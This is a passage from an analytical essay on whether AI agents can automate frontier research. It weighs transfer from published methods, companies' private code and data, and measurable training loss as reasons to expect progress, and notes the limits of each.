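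The transfer explanation is that rare jobs have common parts, and those percentages are good evidence for it. If expert researchers mostly combine published methods, a model that knows the methods can do the same for a problem nobody has posted. The models' more efficient runs were also mostly combinations of methods, while their weaker runs were mostly tuning. The explanation fails where the parts are missing from public sources, as with code for training a model across thousands of chips. TasteVal could not test that case because each run used one GPU. The explanation also doesn't cover the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn left out.

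**AI companies have private data and can make more.** A task that is rare on GitHub may be common inside OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code, which they hadn't trained on. Their loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Newer models therefore predict private code much better than older ones. Training on other parts of OpenAI's code could be one reason, but the trend alone can't show that. Companies can also generate practice tasks, as they can for decompilation, and they presumably keep records of failed experiments that outsiders never see.

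The need to score attempts limits which practice tasks a company can create. A company can more easily generate a million slow programs to speed up than a million research proposals with the right verdict on each. Private code also records people's decisions but omits most of their reasons. The companies with the best access to private data still reported short horizons for their own work. If Naam's comparison is even roughly right, access to the code has not been enough.

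**Research outcomes are measurable.** Training loss is a number, so an agent can lower it by experiment, as in Karpathy's autoresearch. The agent doesn't need a library of examples if it can find the answer by experiment. This is probably the strongest of the three replies for small models, where a run takes minutes, but it is weaker for the largest models, where each experiment is slow and expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a program could score in about ten minutes, and they warn that this may overstate how well models would do at frontier research.

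Loss also captures only some of what researchers want. It doesn't show whether a model is honest or whether a surprising result deserves another month of work. Someone has to design a measure for such questions before an agent can optimise it, and designing evaluations is the task where METR's staff found nothing useful in the models' attempts.
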